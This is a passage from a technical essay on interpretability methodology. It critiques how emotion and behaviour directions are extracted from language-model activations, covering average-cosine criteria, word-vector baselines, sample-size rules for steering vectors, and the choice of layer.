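where c is the average cosine over all pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so

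c ≥ −1/(k − 1)

If the original vectors all have the same length, the scaled ones also sum to zero, and c equals −1/(k − 1) exactly. For 21 emotions this is −0.05, wherever the vectors point.

Two sets of four vectors show how little the average reveals:

- happy (1, 0.1), joyful (1, −0.1), sad (−1, 0.1), gloomy (−1, −0.1)
- happy (1, 0), angry (0, 1), sad (−1, 0), calm (0, −1)

The four vectors in each set have equal lengths and sum to zero, so the average cosine between them is −1/3 in both sets. But in the first set, happy and joyful point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98, while no two vectors in the second set have a positive cosine.

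This matters for *Shared Emotion Geometry*, where Jeong subtracts the mean over 21 categories and then selects, for each model, the layer with the lowest average cosine. That is the layer where the scaled vectors come closest to cancelling out, which depends mostly on how equal their original lengths are. Jeong describes it as the layer where the emotions are maximally separated, but this method could select a layer with no emotional information. If the 21 averages differed only by random errors of similar size, their average cosine would be close to −0.05.

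The layers selected this way are 35 to 58 percent of the way through the models. They may well be good layers, but meeting this criterion isn't evidence that they are. Jeong released the average cosine at every layer with the paper, so anyone can check how far the values rise above −0.05 and whether unequal vector lengths explain the rise.

The standard deviation of the cosines, which Jeong also reports, is no easier to interpret. It could be low or very high when we can't tell the 21 emotions apart. Random errors would produce a low standard deviation, because the cosines would all be close to −0.05, and two tight clusters at opposite ends of one axis would produce a very high one. Jeong treats a high value as a sign that a model distinguishes the emotions well, but the highest of the twelve, 0.333, belongs to the base version of Gemma-3 1B, which Jeong considers the least mature model.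 The lowest, 0.093, belongs to Mistral 7B Instruct.

With a neutral baseline, the average cosine can vary freely, but it largely measures the shift from neutral to emotional text that all the vectors share. If that shift grows from 1 to 3 in the earlier happy–sad example, the vectors become (3, 0.8) and (3, −0.8), and their cosine rises from 0.22 to 0.87. The distance between them is still 1.6, so a classifier could separate happy texts from sad ones as well as before.

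### Scores on new text

An average cosine also leaves out how widely individual texts scatter around their emotion's average. AUROC reflects this scatter because it compares individual texts. The score means little if those texts were used to compute the direction, and how much new texts differ from the ones used also matters.

Sofroniew and colleagues encountered this problem when they looked for a representation of a character's emotion that would persist even while the character talked about something else. They trained a logistic-regression probe on dialogues and tested it on a held-out 10 percent. Random guessing among the 15 emotions would be right 6.7 percent of the time. The probe was right 39 percent of the time when a character with an unexpressed emotion discussed a neutral topic, and 83 percent when the character discussed other people.

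They then ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents. Even the highest-scoring passages had very low scores and little discernible emotional content. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. The test could not expose this problem because the test dialogues came from the same prompts and so had the same peculiarities.

The vectors from stories do better on natural text. In the earlier replication on Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell ran 171 of them over 47,274 documents from sources such as chat logs and the Pile, a public collection of text. For every emotion, the average score on its own stories was at least one standard deviation above the average on natural text, and the median gap was about two standard deviations. Some gap was inevitable because the vectors came from those stories. The highest-scoring passages are more informative,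 and most of them expressed the vector's emotion.

The highest-scoring tokens in those passages fit the emotions much less well than the passages themselves did. For 90 of the 171 vectors, the highest-scoring token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Many of the numerals came from placeholders for people's names, as in "NAME_1 was overjoyed". Across the top 20 documents for each emotion, 148 documents contained the emotion word, and that word was the highest-scoring token in only nine of them. Most of the passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked high for both.

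As a baseline, Hollowell repeated the analysis with 200 random directions. Their top tokens were numerals, punctuation, spaces or function words 66 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the emotion vectors. The emotion vectors pick out meaningful words more often than random directions do, but a single top token is still poor evidence of what a direction represents.

The same test shows that two of the four properties don't always occur together. Hollowell collected the 20 top-scoring passages for each of 16 fear-related emotions, 320 in all, and found only 72 different peak tokens. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages, as did "on edge" and "unnerved". These vectors detect fear in new text, but their highest scores don't distinguish one kind of fear from another, and Hollowell describes them as acting like one detector for a racing heart.

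### Human ratings and output words

A vector can work on new text and still track something other than the concept. The common check is to correlate the vectors' first principal component with human valence ratings. This correlation was 0.81 for Claude and 0.72 for Gemma 2 27B.

These figures come from the 45 emotions that appear in both the list of 171 and a 1977 rating study. When Hollowell resampled the 45, the 95 percent interval for Gemma ran from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference from Claude may be due to chance. The check also tests only pleasantness, so a set of vectors that represented nothing else would pass it perfectly but could not be used to distinguish fear from disgust. The corresponding check for arousal depends on the word list. Gemma's second component correlated with arousal ratings at 0.67 when computed on all 171 emotions, but at a median of 0.43 when Hollowell recomputed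 the components on random sets of 27.

Much of the match with valence is available before a model does any processing. Hollowell extended the test on word embeddings alone, which averages the embedding-table entries for each story's tokens, to all six Gemma 2 models:

| Correlation with human ratings | Embedding table | Two-thirds of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.48 to 0.51 | 0.71 to 0.78 |
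| Arousal | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.36 to 0.67 |

In the 27-billion-parameter base model, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" already had a cosine of 0.96 in the embedding table, compared with 0.99 at layer 31. But none of the correlations for arousal in the embedding table was statistically significant, so most of that structure has to come from the layers.

In the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, the valence correlation was close to zero (0.03 to 0.07) until Hollowell removed the neutral components. The valence information was already in the table, but a larger source of variation obscured it.

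Words alone also explain a result from the same study that looks like strong evidence of a shared representation. Hollowell fitted a linear map from one Gemma model's emotion vectors to another's, and used it to predict the vectors for emotions left out of the fitting. The prediction was nearly always closest to the right one of the 171 vectors. But when Hollowell gave the two models stories on different topics, simple word counts from those stories identified the right emotion about 88 percent of the time, as well as the mapped vectors did.

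Another check lists the words that a vector makes more likely. Researchers multiply the vector by the matrix that normally converts the last layer's activations into vocabulary scores, then list the highest-scoring tokens. In Claude, the vector for "sad" raises the scores of "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and the one for "desperate" raises those of "urgent" and "bankrupt".

The lists from Gemma 2 are messier. Hollowell had Claude grade the top five tokens for twelve emotions in each of the six models, and counted an emotion as a success if at least two tokens were related to it. In each model, between seven and eleven emotions succeeded. "Calm" succeeded in only one model, because in the others its top tokens were pleasant in a general way rather than related to calm. In the 9-billion-parameter base model, the top token for "guilty" was "tagHelperRunner", which looks like a name from computer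 code.

A bad word list doesn't prove that the direction is bad, because the matrix is designed to read the last layer's output and the vector comes from two-thirds of the way through the model. The list also depends on whether the vector goes through the normalisation that Gemma applies to its activations before the final matrix, which multiplies some entries by as much as 82. When Hollowell applied this step to the emotion vectors of the 27-billion-parameter base model, "guilt" dropped out of the top five words for "guilty". A good list doesn't prove much either, since a vector that only captured which words appear near "sad" would also favour "grief" and "tears".

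### The word-vector control

To test how much word associations alone could explain, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the usual analyses on static word vectors instead of a language model's activations. A static word vector summarises which words a word tends to appear near, and is the same in every sentence. To represent a story, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of all its words, ignoring their order. If a direction computed from such averages detects an emotion, the detection can't depend on understanding the story.

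The original stories from the Claude study are not public, so Barenholtz used a smaller set from an independent replication by Foluso Ogunlana. A Qwen model had written stories about 12 emotions and 100 topics using the Claude study's prompt, which forbids the emotion word and its synonyms. Of the 1,300 texts, 493 were discarded, almost all because they named an emotion anyway, which left 709 stories and 98 neutral dialogues.

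Barenholtz set aside a quarter of the topics (188 stories) for testing and computed two directions for each emotion. The story direction follows the Claude recipe. The word direction, which uses no stories, is the emotion word's vector minus the average vector of the other eleven words, cleaned in the same way. The table gives the results for three standard collections of word vectors. Accuracy is the share of test stories for which the right emotion scored highest.

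| Word vectors | AUROC, story direction | AUROC, word direction | Accuracy, story direction | Accuracy, word direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.838 | 0.752 | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.873 | 0.779 | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.876 | 0.802 | 51.1% | 31.4% |

Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5 and an accuracy of 8.3 percent. Averaged word vectors are therefore enough to identify emotions in stories that never name them, even on new topics. The ban removes the word "desperate" but leaves the words describing the arrest, the lost job and the wife's departure, which are typical of fiction about desperate people.

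The story directions scored 0.07 to 0.09 higher in AUROC than the word directions, with 95 percent intervals that together run from 0.04 to 0.13. Stories therefore add something that the emotion word alone doesn't. But both kinds of direction are static vectors, so the gap doesn't measure how much a language model would add.

Barenholtz also used GoEmotions, whose comments people wrote without any such ban. Across 27 emotions, averaged word vectors had a mean AUROC between 0.79 and 0.82. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word, a synonym or a related form took out about a quarter of the data and lowered the score by only about one point. On eight emotions from the same dataset, the cleaned vectors of Khan and colleagues averaged 0.88 in one Qwen model and 0.89 in the other, and their raw vectors about 0.61. The sets of emotions differ, so the exact margins mean little, but 0.61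 is a weak score for a language model when averaged word vectors can reach 0.8.

Barenholtz did not run a language model on the 709 stories, so we don't know how much better one would do than static vectors. A parallel analysis of pain gives some idea. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in each of 25 open models that separates sentences about painful situations from matched controls. On the same sentences, static vectors scored an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, while the models scored 0.91 to 1.00, each at its best layer. The models' advantage was clearer on the harder task of separating pain from intense positive experiences, where static vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71 but every model's direction separated the two.

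The pain study also shows how the baseline can make a direction look specific. Its pain direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the fear direction, but the study had subtracted controls that included sentences about fear. With neutral sentences as the baseline for both directions, the cosine was 0.58. Static vectors showed the same pattern.

Sofroniew and colleagues had expected some of this, writing that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, or even to the emotion words, might reveal similar structure. They presented the geometry as a sanity check, and their argument that the vectors represent more than vocabulary depends on other experiments.

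### Changing a number, changing a preference

In one of those experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the dose in the Tylenol prompt and measured Claude's emotion projections at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before Claude's reply.

In another version, a cheerful user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams, says the pain has gone and asks for help getting more. The early layers show no systematic difference between the prompts at the digit that differs. In later layers, the projection on "terrified" is higher for the dangerous dose, and the gap is especially clear at the colon.

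Averaged word vectors can't usefully reproduce this. Replacing one number with another shifts the average by the same amount in any sentence of equal length, whether the number counts milligrams, steps or photographs. For a "terrified" score to rise at 8,000 milligrams but not at 8,000 steps, a system has to combine the number with its context. Barenholtz agrees that the word-vector control can't address these prompts. However, the prompts are a small, hand-picked set that tests a few emotions in one model. They show that some of Claude's vectors respond to meaning, but they don't measure how much of the score on an ordinary story comes from vocabulary.

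Steering provides a different kind of evidence, but only if the researcher measures the right thing. In *Extracting and Steering*, Jeong added emotion vectors to nine small models and measured how much the projection on the same emotion rose. The rise ranged from 16 in one Llama model to 7,591 in one Gemma model. Some rise is almost guaranteed, because adding a vector to an activation increases the activation's projection on that vector. The size of the rise depends heavily on the length of the model's activations, because Jeong scaled each added vector according to that length.

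Jeong's test of the output is more convincing. It used a separate emotion classifier to score the text before and after steering, and the scores shifted in the intended direction in 37 of 40 cases. In GPT-2, steering an aggressive passage toward calm at a strength of 0.01 left the classifier's probability of anger at 0.945. At 0.02, the probability of anger was 0.041, and the probability of joy had risen from 0.001 to 0.527.

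Text that passes a classifier may still be incoherent or repetitive. Jeong also measured perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Strong steering multiplied perplexity by 125 in the base version of Llama-3.2 3B, a sign of incoherent text. In Gemma-3 it fell, but only because the model had started repeating words, as in "contentment contentment", which makes text easy to predict.

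Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether emotion vectors affect Claude's choices. They wrote 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and asked Claude to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They used the choices to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess ratings. They also asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and recorded the projections on the emotion vectors while it processed the activity's name. An activity's Elo score had a correlation of 0.71 with its projection on "blissful" and −0.74 with its projection on "hostile".

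The results so far come only from reading activations. For the steering test, they divided the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector across the middle layers at the tokens of one half. The vector was half as long as a typical activation. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. They repeated this with 35 emotions. The more strongly an emotion's projection had correlated with preference, the more its vector changed preference, with a correlation of 0.85.

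A static control can't explain this result, because it has no output to steer. But the 35 emotions differ greatly in valence, and a correlation of 0.85 could arise if all the vectors acted through a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant. Showing that "blissful" has an effect of its own would require comparing it with equally pleasant emotions, such as pride or calm, on a choice where those emotions should lead to different answers.

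## How many examples are needed, and which

A concept direction can be inaccurate because of random error or bias. Random error depends on which examples happen to be used. If a researcher replaced twenty stories about frightened people with twenty others written to the same instructions, the vector would shift a little. It would shift less if each set had two hundred stories. Bias comes from something the examples share besides the concept, such as an outdoor setting, and adding more stories of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

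Suppose the average difference between frightened and neutral stories has a component of length 1 along the fear direction and a perpendicular component of length 0.5 along an outdoor direction. As the researcher adds more stories, the cosine between the resulting vector and the fear direction approaches 1/√1.25 = 0.89 rather than 1.

### The sample-size rule

Each pair of texts has one text with the concept and one without, and the difference between their activations is the pair's difference vector. Directional agreement, c, is the average cosine similarity between difference vectors from different pairs. We assume that the pairs are independent and that every difference vector has length 1.

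Let μ be the average difference over all the pairs the researcher could have drawn. Its direction is the true one in the sense that the estimate would converge to it with unlimited examples of this kind. The average dot product of two independent difference vectors is μ · μ. This average is also c, so μ has length √c.

Now let m be the mean of n difference vectors. Multiplying out its squared length gives n products of a vector with itself, each equal to 1, and n(n − 1) products of separate vectors, which average c:

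‖m‖² ≈ (n + n(n − 1)c) / n² = (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

The projection of m on the true direction averages √c. Dividing this by the length of m gives the expected cosine:

cosine with the true direction ≈ √( nc / (1 + (n − 1)c) )

With c = 0.3, three pairs give √(0.9 / 1.6) = 0.75 and ten give √(3 / 3.7) = 0.90. With c = 0.04, it takes a hundred pairs to reach √(4 / 4.96) = 0.90.

| Agreement c | 1 pair | 3 pairs | 10 pairs | 100 pairs | Pairs needed for 0.95 |
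|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 83 |
| 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 222 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 916 |

The last column comes from solving the rule for n. To reach a cosine of r, a researcher needs about

n = r² / (1 − r²) × (1 − c) / c

When c is small, halving it roughly doubles the number of pairs needed, so no single number of examples is enough for every concept. A pilot of twenty pairs gives a usable estimate of c, which is the average of the 190 cosines between their difference vectors.

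### Examples on both sides of the subtraction

When the concept texts and baseline texts aren't paired, each group adds its own error to the difference of means. If s is the typical squared distance between one text's activation and its group's average, the squared error is about s/N₊ + s/N₋, where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of concept and baseline texts.

A concept activation vector usually comes from a classifier trained to separate examples of a concept, such as striped objects, from random examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, with the concept examples fixed, the vector's variance falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their proofs cover logistic regression and the difference of means, and their experiments on images, tables and text roughly matched this result.

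The variance in this theorem comes only from drawing the random examples. The fixed concept examples also add error, which a larger baseline does not reduce. Wenkmann and Garreau mention a widely used image collection with about 50 examples per concept. If the baseline also has 50 images, the squared error of a difference of means is s/50 + s/50 = 0.04s. Using 5,000 baseline images lowers it to 0.0202s, and no baseline size can bring it below 0.02s.

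A concept vector's score can be unstable even when the vector is stable. Researchers often score a vector by the share of inputs for which moving along it raises a classifier's output. Wenkmann and Garreau show that this share may keep fluctuating however many examples are used, because a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign of a response that is close to zero.

### How quickly real vectors settle

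Braun measured the effect of sample size in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Each set tests one behaviour, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred dollars in a week. Each pair of examples repeats the same question, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the answer that doesn't. Braun recorded the residual stream at the answer token, after layer 13 of 32.

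For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs. He then drew 25 random subsets at each of several sizes, from 15 to 150 pairs, and computed the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most behaviours, the cosine passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun used 250 pairs per vector in the later experiments.

These cosines are somewhat too high, because the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even if the difference vectors were pure noise, with c = 0, a subset of n pairs would have an expected cosine of √(n/500) with the reference. That is 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150.

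The sample-size rule can be used to correct the measured cosine, which equals the subset's cosine with the true direction divided by the reference's. A measured 0.90 at 100 pairs implies c = 0.031, so the reference has a cosine of 0.97 with the true direction and the subset has 0.90 × 0.97 = 0.87. Similarly, a measured 0.95 at 150 pairs becomes 0.93. Braun's conclusion still holds, but the correction grows as agreement falls. With c = 0.005, 150 pairs would give a measured cosine of 0.78 but a cosine of only 0.66 with the true direction.

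Comparing vectors from two non-overlapping sets of pairs avoids the problem. If the vectors are pure noise, their cosine is then zero on average. The square root of the cosine estimates each vector's cosine with the true direction. If two such sets of 100 pairs give vectors with a cosine of 0.81, each vector has a cosine of about 0.90 with the true direction.

The lengths of the vectors provide another estimate of c. The mean of many difference vectors of length 1 has length √c, so a typical difference vector is 1/√c times as long as the mean. Braun found ratios near 2 for the behaviours that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. These correspond to c of about 0.25 and below 0.06, so a cosine of 0.95 would take about 28 pairs for the easiest behaviours and more than 145 for the hardest. Consistent with this, Braun found that vectors for steerable behaviours settled with fewer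 pairs. The rule assumes equal lengths, which is reasonable here because the lengths within each behaviour varied little compared with their average.

### Agreement predicts steering better than it explains it

In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) compared agreement with steering success on the same 36 behaviours. They computed each vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions. They measured success as the change in the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Behaviours with higher agreement showed larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering moved the model the wrong way.

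Steering often moved the model away from the intended behaviour. This happened on 29 to 43 percent of the test questions, depending on the wording of the training prompts, and on 3 to 50 percent, depending on the behaviour. For the six least steerable behaviours, it happened on about half the questions, and the average effect was negative with some prompt wordings.

More pairs of the same kind would hardly help. Even with c = 0.06, the rule gives a cosine of 0.97 for 250 pairs, so the vector is already close to the best average such pairs can give. But that average describes most individual pairs poorly, since a single pair's difference vector would have a cosine of only about √0.06 = 0.24 with it.

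The evidence linking agreement to steerability is correlational and comes from one model tested on multiple-choice questions. Braun suggests that both may result from the model having one coherent direction for the behaviour, and notes that testing this would require controlling the model's internal representation.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) found no correlation (−0.045) across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked. This need not contradict the finding about directional agreement, which ignores the length of the difference vectors. Bas and Novak measured the size of the separation, and difference vectors can be long and still point in many directions.

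### More examples and stronger steering

Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples behind each vector. They added the vectors at layer 15, multiplied by coefficients from 1 to 10, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers. With few examples, the intended trait was strongest at a low coefficient. With more examples, the trait kept getting stronger at higher coefficients, and text quality collapsed at a higher coefficient. They conclude that 10 examples are enough to find the direction, while 100 or more reduce noise and so allow stronger steering. They plot these curves for only one persona, a vegan.

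Less noise is a plausible explanation, but the vectors' lengths may account for part of the result. Under the sample-size rule with c = 0.04, the mean of 10 difference vectors has length 0.37, and the mean of 100 has length 0.22. The shorter vector multiplied by 8.3 adds as much to the activations as the longer one multiplied by 5. Bas and Novak observed that the raw differences shrank as they added examples.

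The larger sample still helps in this calculation. The vectors from 10 and 100 examples both extend 0.20 along the true direction, but the length of the random part falls from 0.31 to 0.10. Scaling all the vectors to the same length before steering would show how much of the gain comes from removing noise.

The examples were not independent either. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak normally combined ten prompts, five for the behaviour and five against it, with 20 questions to make 200 examples. Adding questions averages out the peculiarities of the questions but not those of the ten prompts.

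### Ten stories against three passages

In *Extracting and Steering*, Jeong extracted emotion vectors in two ways, by having the model write ten stories per emotion and by having it read three prepared passages per emotion. In SmolLM2 1.7B, the average cosine between the 20 emotion vectors was 0.357 with the stories and 0.665 with the passages. The stories gave a lower average cosine in all seven comparisons across models, by 0.035 to 0.308, and Jeong concludes that vectors from generated text separate emotions better.

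The comparison can't show that writing is better than reading, because several other things changed with it:

- **Number of texts.** Each emotion had ten stories but only three passages.
- **Token.** Jeong recorded the activation halfway through each story, but at the last token of each passage.
- **Text.** Each model wrote its own stories, while all the models read the same passages.
- **Prompt.** A request such as "write a sad story" names the emotion, and attention can carry that word's information to every later token.

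Later tokens can't affect an activation, so a model reading its own story after the same prompt would have the same activations as when writing it, apart from rounding. The difference between the two methods must come from the text, the prompt and the recording point, and all seven comparisons changed these together.

The small samples also make the average cosine hard to interpret. Error in the shared neutral average raises it, but error in one emotion's stories lowers it by lengthening that emotion's vector without making it more like the others. A low average cosine can therefore result from noise.

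Jeong's check suggests that this happened. Recomputing the average cosine with one story left out each time lowered it from 0.357 to an average of 0.337, so by this measure nine stories separate the emotions better than ten. If the neutral average stayed the same, going from ten stories to nine raises the random part of each vector's squared length by a ninth. If e is the random part's share of the squared length with ten stories, the observed fall requires 1 + e/9 = 0.357 / 0.337, so e is about 53 percent. The same calculation for the passages, where the average fell from 0.665 to 0.653, gives 4 percent. These rough estimates leave open the possibility that the stories scored better because their vectors were noisier.

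Some of the ten stories may also have been duplicates. Jeong generated them by rotating through five prompt templates at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Unless something else in the prompts varied, each template would have produced the same story twice.

The reported effect size is a Cohen's d of −107.5, where values around 0.8 usually count as large. It is the gap between the two methods divided by the spread of the leave-one-out results. That spread was only about 0.003 because each of the ten results uses nine stories, and any two results share eight of them. Treating the results as independent measurements greatly understates the uncertainty. For ten stories, the usual leave-one-out correction multiplies the spread by 2.8, which gives a standard error of about 0.009.

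The p-value of 0.007 adds little beyond the fact that the two groups of values don't overlap. There are 286 ways to choose which 3 of the 13 values belong to the passages, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/286 = 0.007. Any gap without overlap would have produced it, whether the averages differed by 0.3 or by 0.03. The gap in SmolLM2 is still far too large to be an accident of which stories Jeong used, though we can't tell its cause from these statistics.

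### When the examples agree on the wrong thing

Everything the pairs share contributes to directional agreement, so a biased set of examples can have very high agreement. In another experiment, Braun put an instruction before each question, asking for the behaviour in one half of the pair and discouraging it in the other. When these prompts had no answer token at the end, vectors from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with their reference for most behaviours. Noise would have given a cosine of 0.14, so it does not explain the agreement.

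Yet these vectors did not steer better than the others. Braun compared seven prompt formats and found cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors for the same behaviour, so they can't all be precise estimates of one direction. The pairs with instructions all differed in the same wording as well as in the behaviour. The recording position also matters, because activations before the answer token capture the choice of an answer, while those at the token capture the preparation of whatever follows. But all the steering tests used questions in the original format, which may have favoured the vectors from that format.

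An unwanted feature such as the answer letter can add either random error or bias, depending on how the pairs are designed. Suppose changing the letter from A to B moves the activation three times as far as changing the behaviour does, and at right angles to it. If the impatient answer is always B, every pair has the same difference vector. Agreement between pairs is then 1, but the vector's cosine with the behaviour direction is only 1/√10 = 0.32, and adding more pairs can't raise it.

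If the letters are random instead, agreement falls to 1/10, and 83 pairs give a cosine of 0.95. If exactly half the impatient answers are B, the letter's effect cancels, and two pairs are enough in this simplified case. Balancing the examples can therefore help more than adding many more of them.

### Stories on the same topic

The recipe used on Claude has 1,200 stories per emotion, but they cover only 100 topics, with 12 stories on each. Two stories about a frightened chef have more in common than stories about a frightened chef and a frightened neighbour. If the topic accounts for a share ρ of the variation among one emotion's stories, then n stories with k per topic are worth only

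n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, the 1,200 stories are worth 1,200 / 4.3 = 279. Writing 24 stories per topic would raise this only to 304, whereas doubling the number of topics would raise it to 558.

Subtracting the mean over emotions removes what a topic contributes to every emotion, but not what is specific to a combination of topic and emotion, such as burnt food that might appear in stories about frightened chefs but not contented ones. The relevant ρ is therefore the share that remains after the subtraction, which could be much smaller than 0.3.

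Shared topics can also inflate test scores. If a researcher holds out random stories, they cover the same topics as the stories used to compute the direction, so topic-specific peculiarities in the direction can raise its score. Barenholtz, who used one story per emotion and topic, therefore held out whole topics.

The dialogue classifier in the Claude study did well on unseen dialogues but failed on natural documents, probably because of a similar overlap. More dialogues from the same prompts would have reduced its random error but not the bias from this overlap.

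Comparing vectors built from different kinds of examples is a better check. Sofroniew and colleagues also averaged activations over dialogues, grouping each speaker's turns by that speaker's own emotion. On a set of emotional prompts, the readings from these vectors and from the story vectors had an average squared correlation of 0.66. When the researchers grouped the same turns by the other speaker's emotion, the new vectors were nearly at right angles to the first dialogue vectors. The same dialogues can therefore yield two different directions for "sad", depending on whose sadness the label describes, and adding more dialogues would not remove the difference.

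### Who wrote the stories

The writer of the examples can matter as much as the model that processes them. van der Ben and colleagues had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write nine stories for each of 171 emotions, then extracted emotion vectors from each model using each set of stories. For each combination, the table gives the highest correlation at any layer between the main axes of the emotion vectors and human ratings.

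| Model reading | Writer of the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence hardly depends on which model wrote the stories, but arousal is about twice as strong or more with Gemma's stories. Apertus also did better with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the advantage doesn't come from giving a model text in its own style. van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of excitement, but they did not analyse the texts to check.

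Arousal may be missing because Apertus wrote equally tense stories for "calm" and "terrified", a bias that more stories of the same kind wouldn't fix. The cause may instead be random error. With only nine stories per emotion, if Apertus's stories merely vary more, random error could hide a weaker axis such as arousal while leaving valence visible. The result appears in both models, but both read the same stories, so this doesn't show which explanation is right. Having Apertus write 100 stories per emotion would test this. If the arousal correlation rose well above 0.2, the cause would be random error, and if it stayed low, the cause would be the writing.

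The effect of the writer also complicates comparisons between models. If each model reads only its own stories, their vectors could differ because the stories differ or because the models represent emotion differently. Hollowell avoided this by having Claude write all the stories for Gemma 2 27B, as Claude had done in the original study. But the resulting vectors describe how Gemma represents emotion in Claude's fiction, which may differ from how it represents emotion in text written by people.

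## Which layers hold a readable direction

The same examples give a different direction at every layer. Early layers mostly represent the current word, middle layers combine it with information from earlier tokens, and the last layers increasingly hold information for predicting the next token. A direction for fear from an early layer may therefore separate "scream" from "picnic" but fail to detect fear in "the footsteps stopped outside her door", where no single word is frightening.

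### How context reaches a word

Sofroniew and colleagues followed this process in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with pairs of prompts that differ in a single word. In one pair, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately. Both versions continue with the same text about a big anniversary party. At the word "hard" or "good", the projection on the "happy" vector differs most in the early layers. Over the shared text, there is hardly any difference in the early layers but still a substantial one in the late layers. The late-layer difference peaks at "throwing", near the start of the shared text, and continues at a low level through the rest, but it is very pronounced at the colon just before Claude's reply.

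The difference could only appear after the embedding layer, because "party" has the same embedding in both prompts. It is more informative that the difference lasts into the late layers, even though the party sounds equally cheerful in both.

Negation shows a similar delay. Whether a user reports feeling an emotion or not feeling it, the early layers give similar positive projections at the emotion word. By the late layers, the projection has dropped to nearly zero if the statement is negated but remains strongly positive if it isn't. At "now", which ends the user's statement, however, the projections already differ in the early layers, while at the colon before the reply they differ only in the later layers.

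Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 texts in which one person feels one emotion, another person feels a different one, and a later statement mentions both people again. At each emotion word, the projection onto the matching emotion's direction is high from the early layers onward. At a later word such as "her", the projection for that person's emotion starts low and rises in the later layers, while the projection for the other person's emotion stays low. The word "her" doesn't express an emotion, so attention must have moved that information from the earlier sentence.

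These results come from small sets of hand-written prompts in one model, with no layer numbers given for "early" and "late". They show why a single layer can't suit every purpose. An early layer is enough for detecting emotional words, but identifying whose fear a pronoun refers to requires a later one.

### Whether the emotions keep their arrangement

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors change their positions relative to one another as depth increases. At each of 14 evenly spaced layers from the central part of Claude, they computed the cosine between every pair of the 171 emotion vectors. They then compared the resulting tables across layers, again using cosine similarity. The arrangement was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones, a range that includes the layer they used for most of their results.

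Hollowell repeated the comparison on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, then extended it to all 46 layers, numbered from 0. The table compares groups of layers with layer 31, about two-thirds of the way through. The neighbour column shows how many of an emotion's ten nearest emotions are also among its ten nearest at layer 31. The last two columns show correlations with human ratings.

| Layers | Similarity to layer 31 | Shared neighbours | Valence | Arousal |
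|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 0.882 | – | 0.479 | 0.179 |
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.93 | 0.465 | 0.229 |
| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.09 | 0.476 | 0.245 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.82 | 0.685 | 0.272 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.76 | 0.735 | 0.646 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.55 | 0.735 | 0.729 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.47 | 0.648 | 0.646 |

A similarity of 0.89 is only slightly above the 0.882 for vectors built from the embedding table alone, so by this measure the first 22 layers add little to what the words already provide. The geometry changes most at layers 22 to 26, then stays almost constant until layer 40. A similarity score between layers is hard to interpret without the embedding table's score as a baseline, which the Claude comparison lacks.

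Arousal appears later than valence, but the table makes the delay look longer than it is because it uses only the second principal component. At layer 26, that component's correlation with arousal ratings is 0.41, while the best combination of the second and third components reaches 0.71, so some of the arousal information lies along the third component.

The vectors can also keep the same arrangement across layers while their directions change. Rotating all 171 vectors together would leave every cosine between them unchanged, so the tables would match. But the original "afraid" vector might no longer detect fear in the rotated activations, so a direction from one layer needs to be tested at another before anyone uses it there.

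### Four layers of SmolLM2

In *Extracting and Steering*, Jeong measured the average cosine similarity among 20 emotion vectors at four of the 24 layers of SmolLM2 1.7B. It was 0.960 at 25 percent depth, 0.357 at 50 percent, 0.407 at 75 percent and 0.930 at the last layer. Jeong says this U-shaped curve holds for all architectures from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. For the other models, Jeong used the middle layer.

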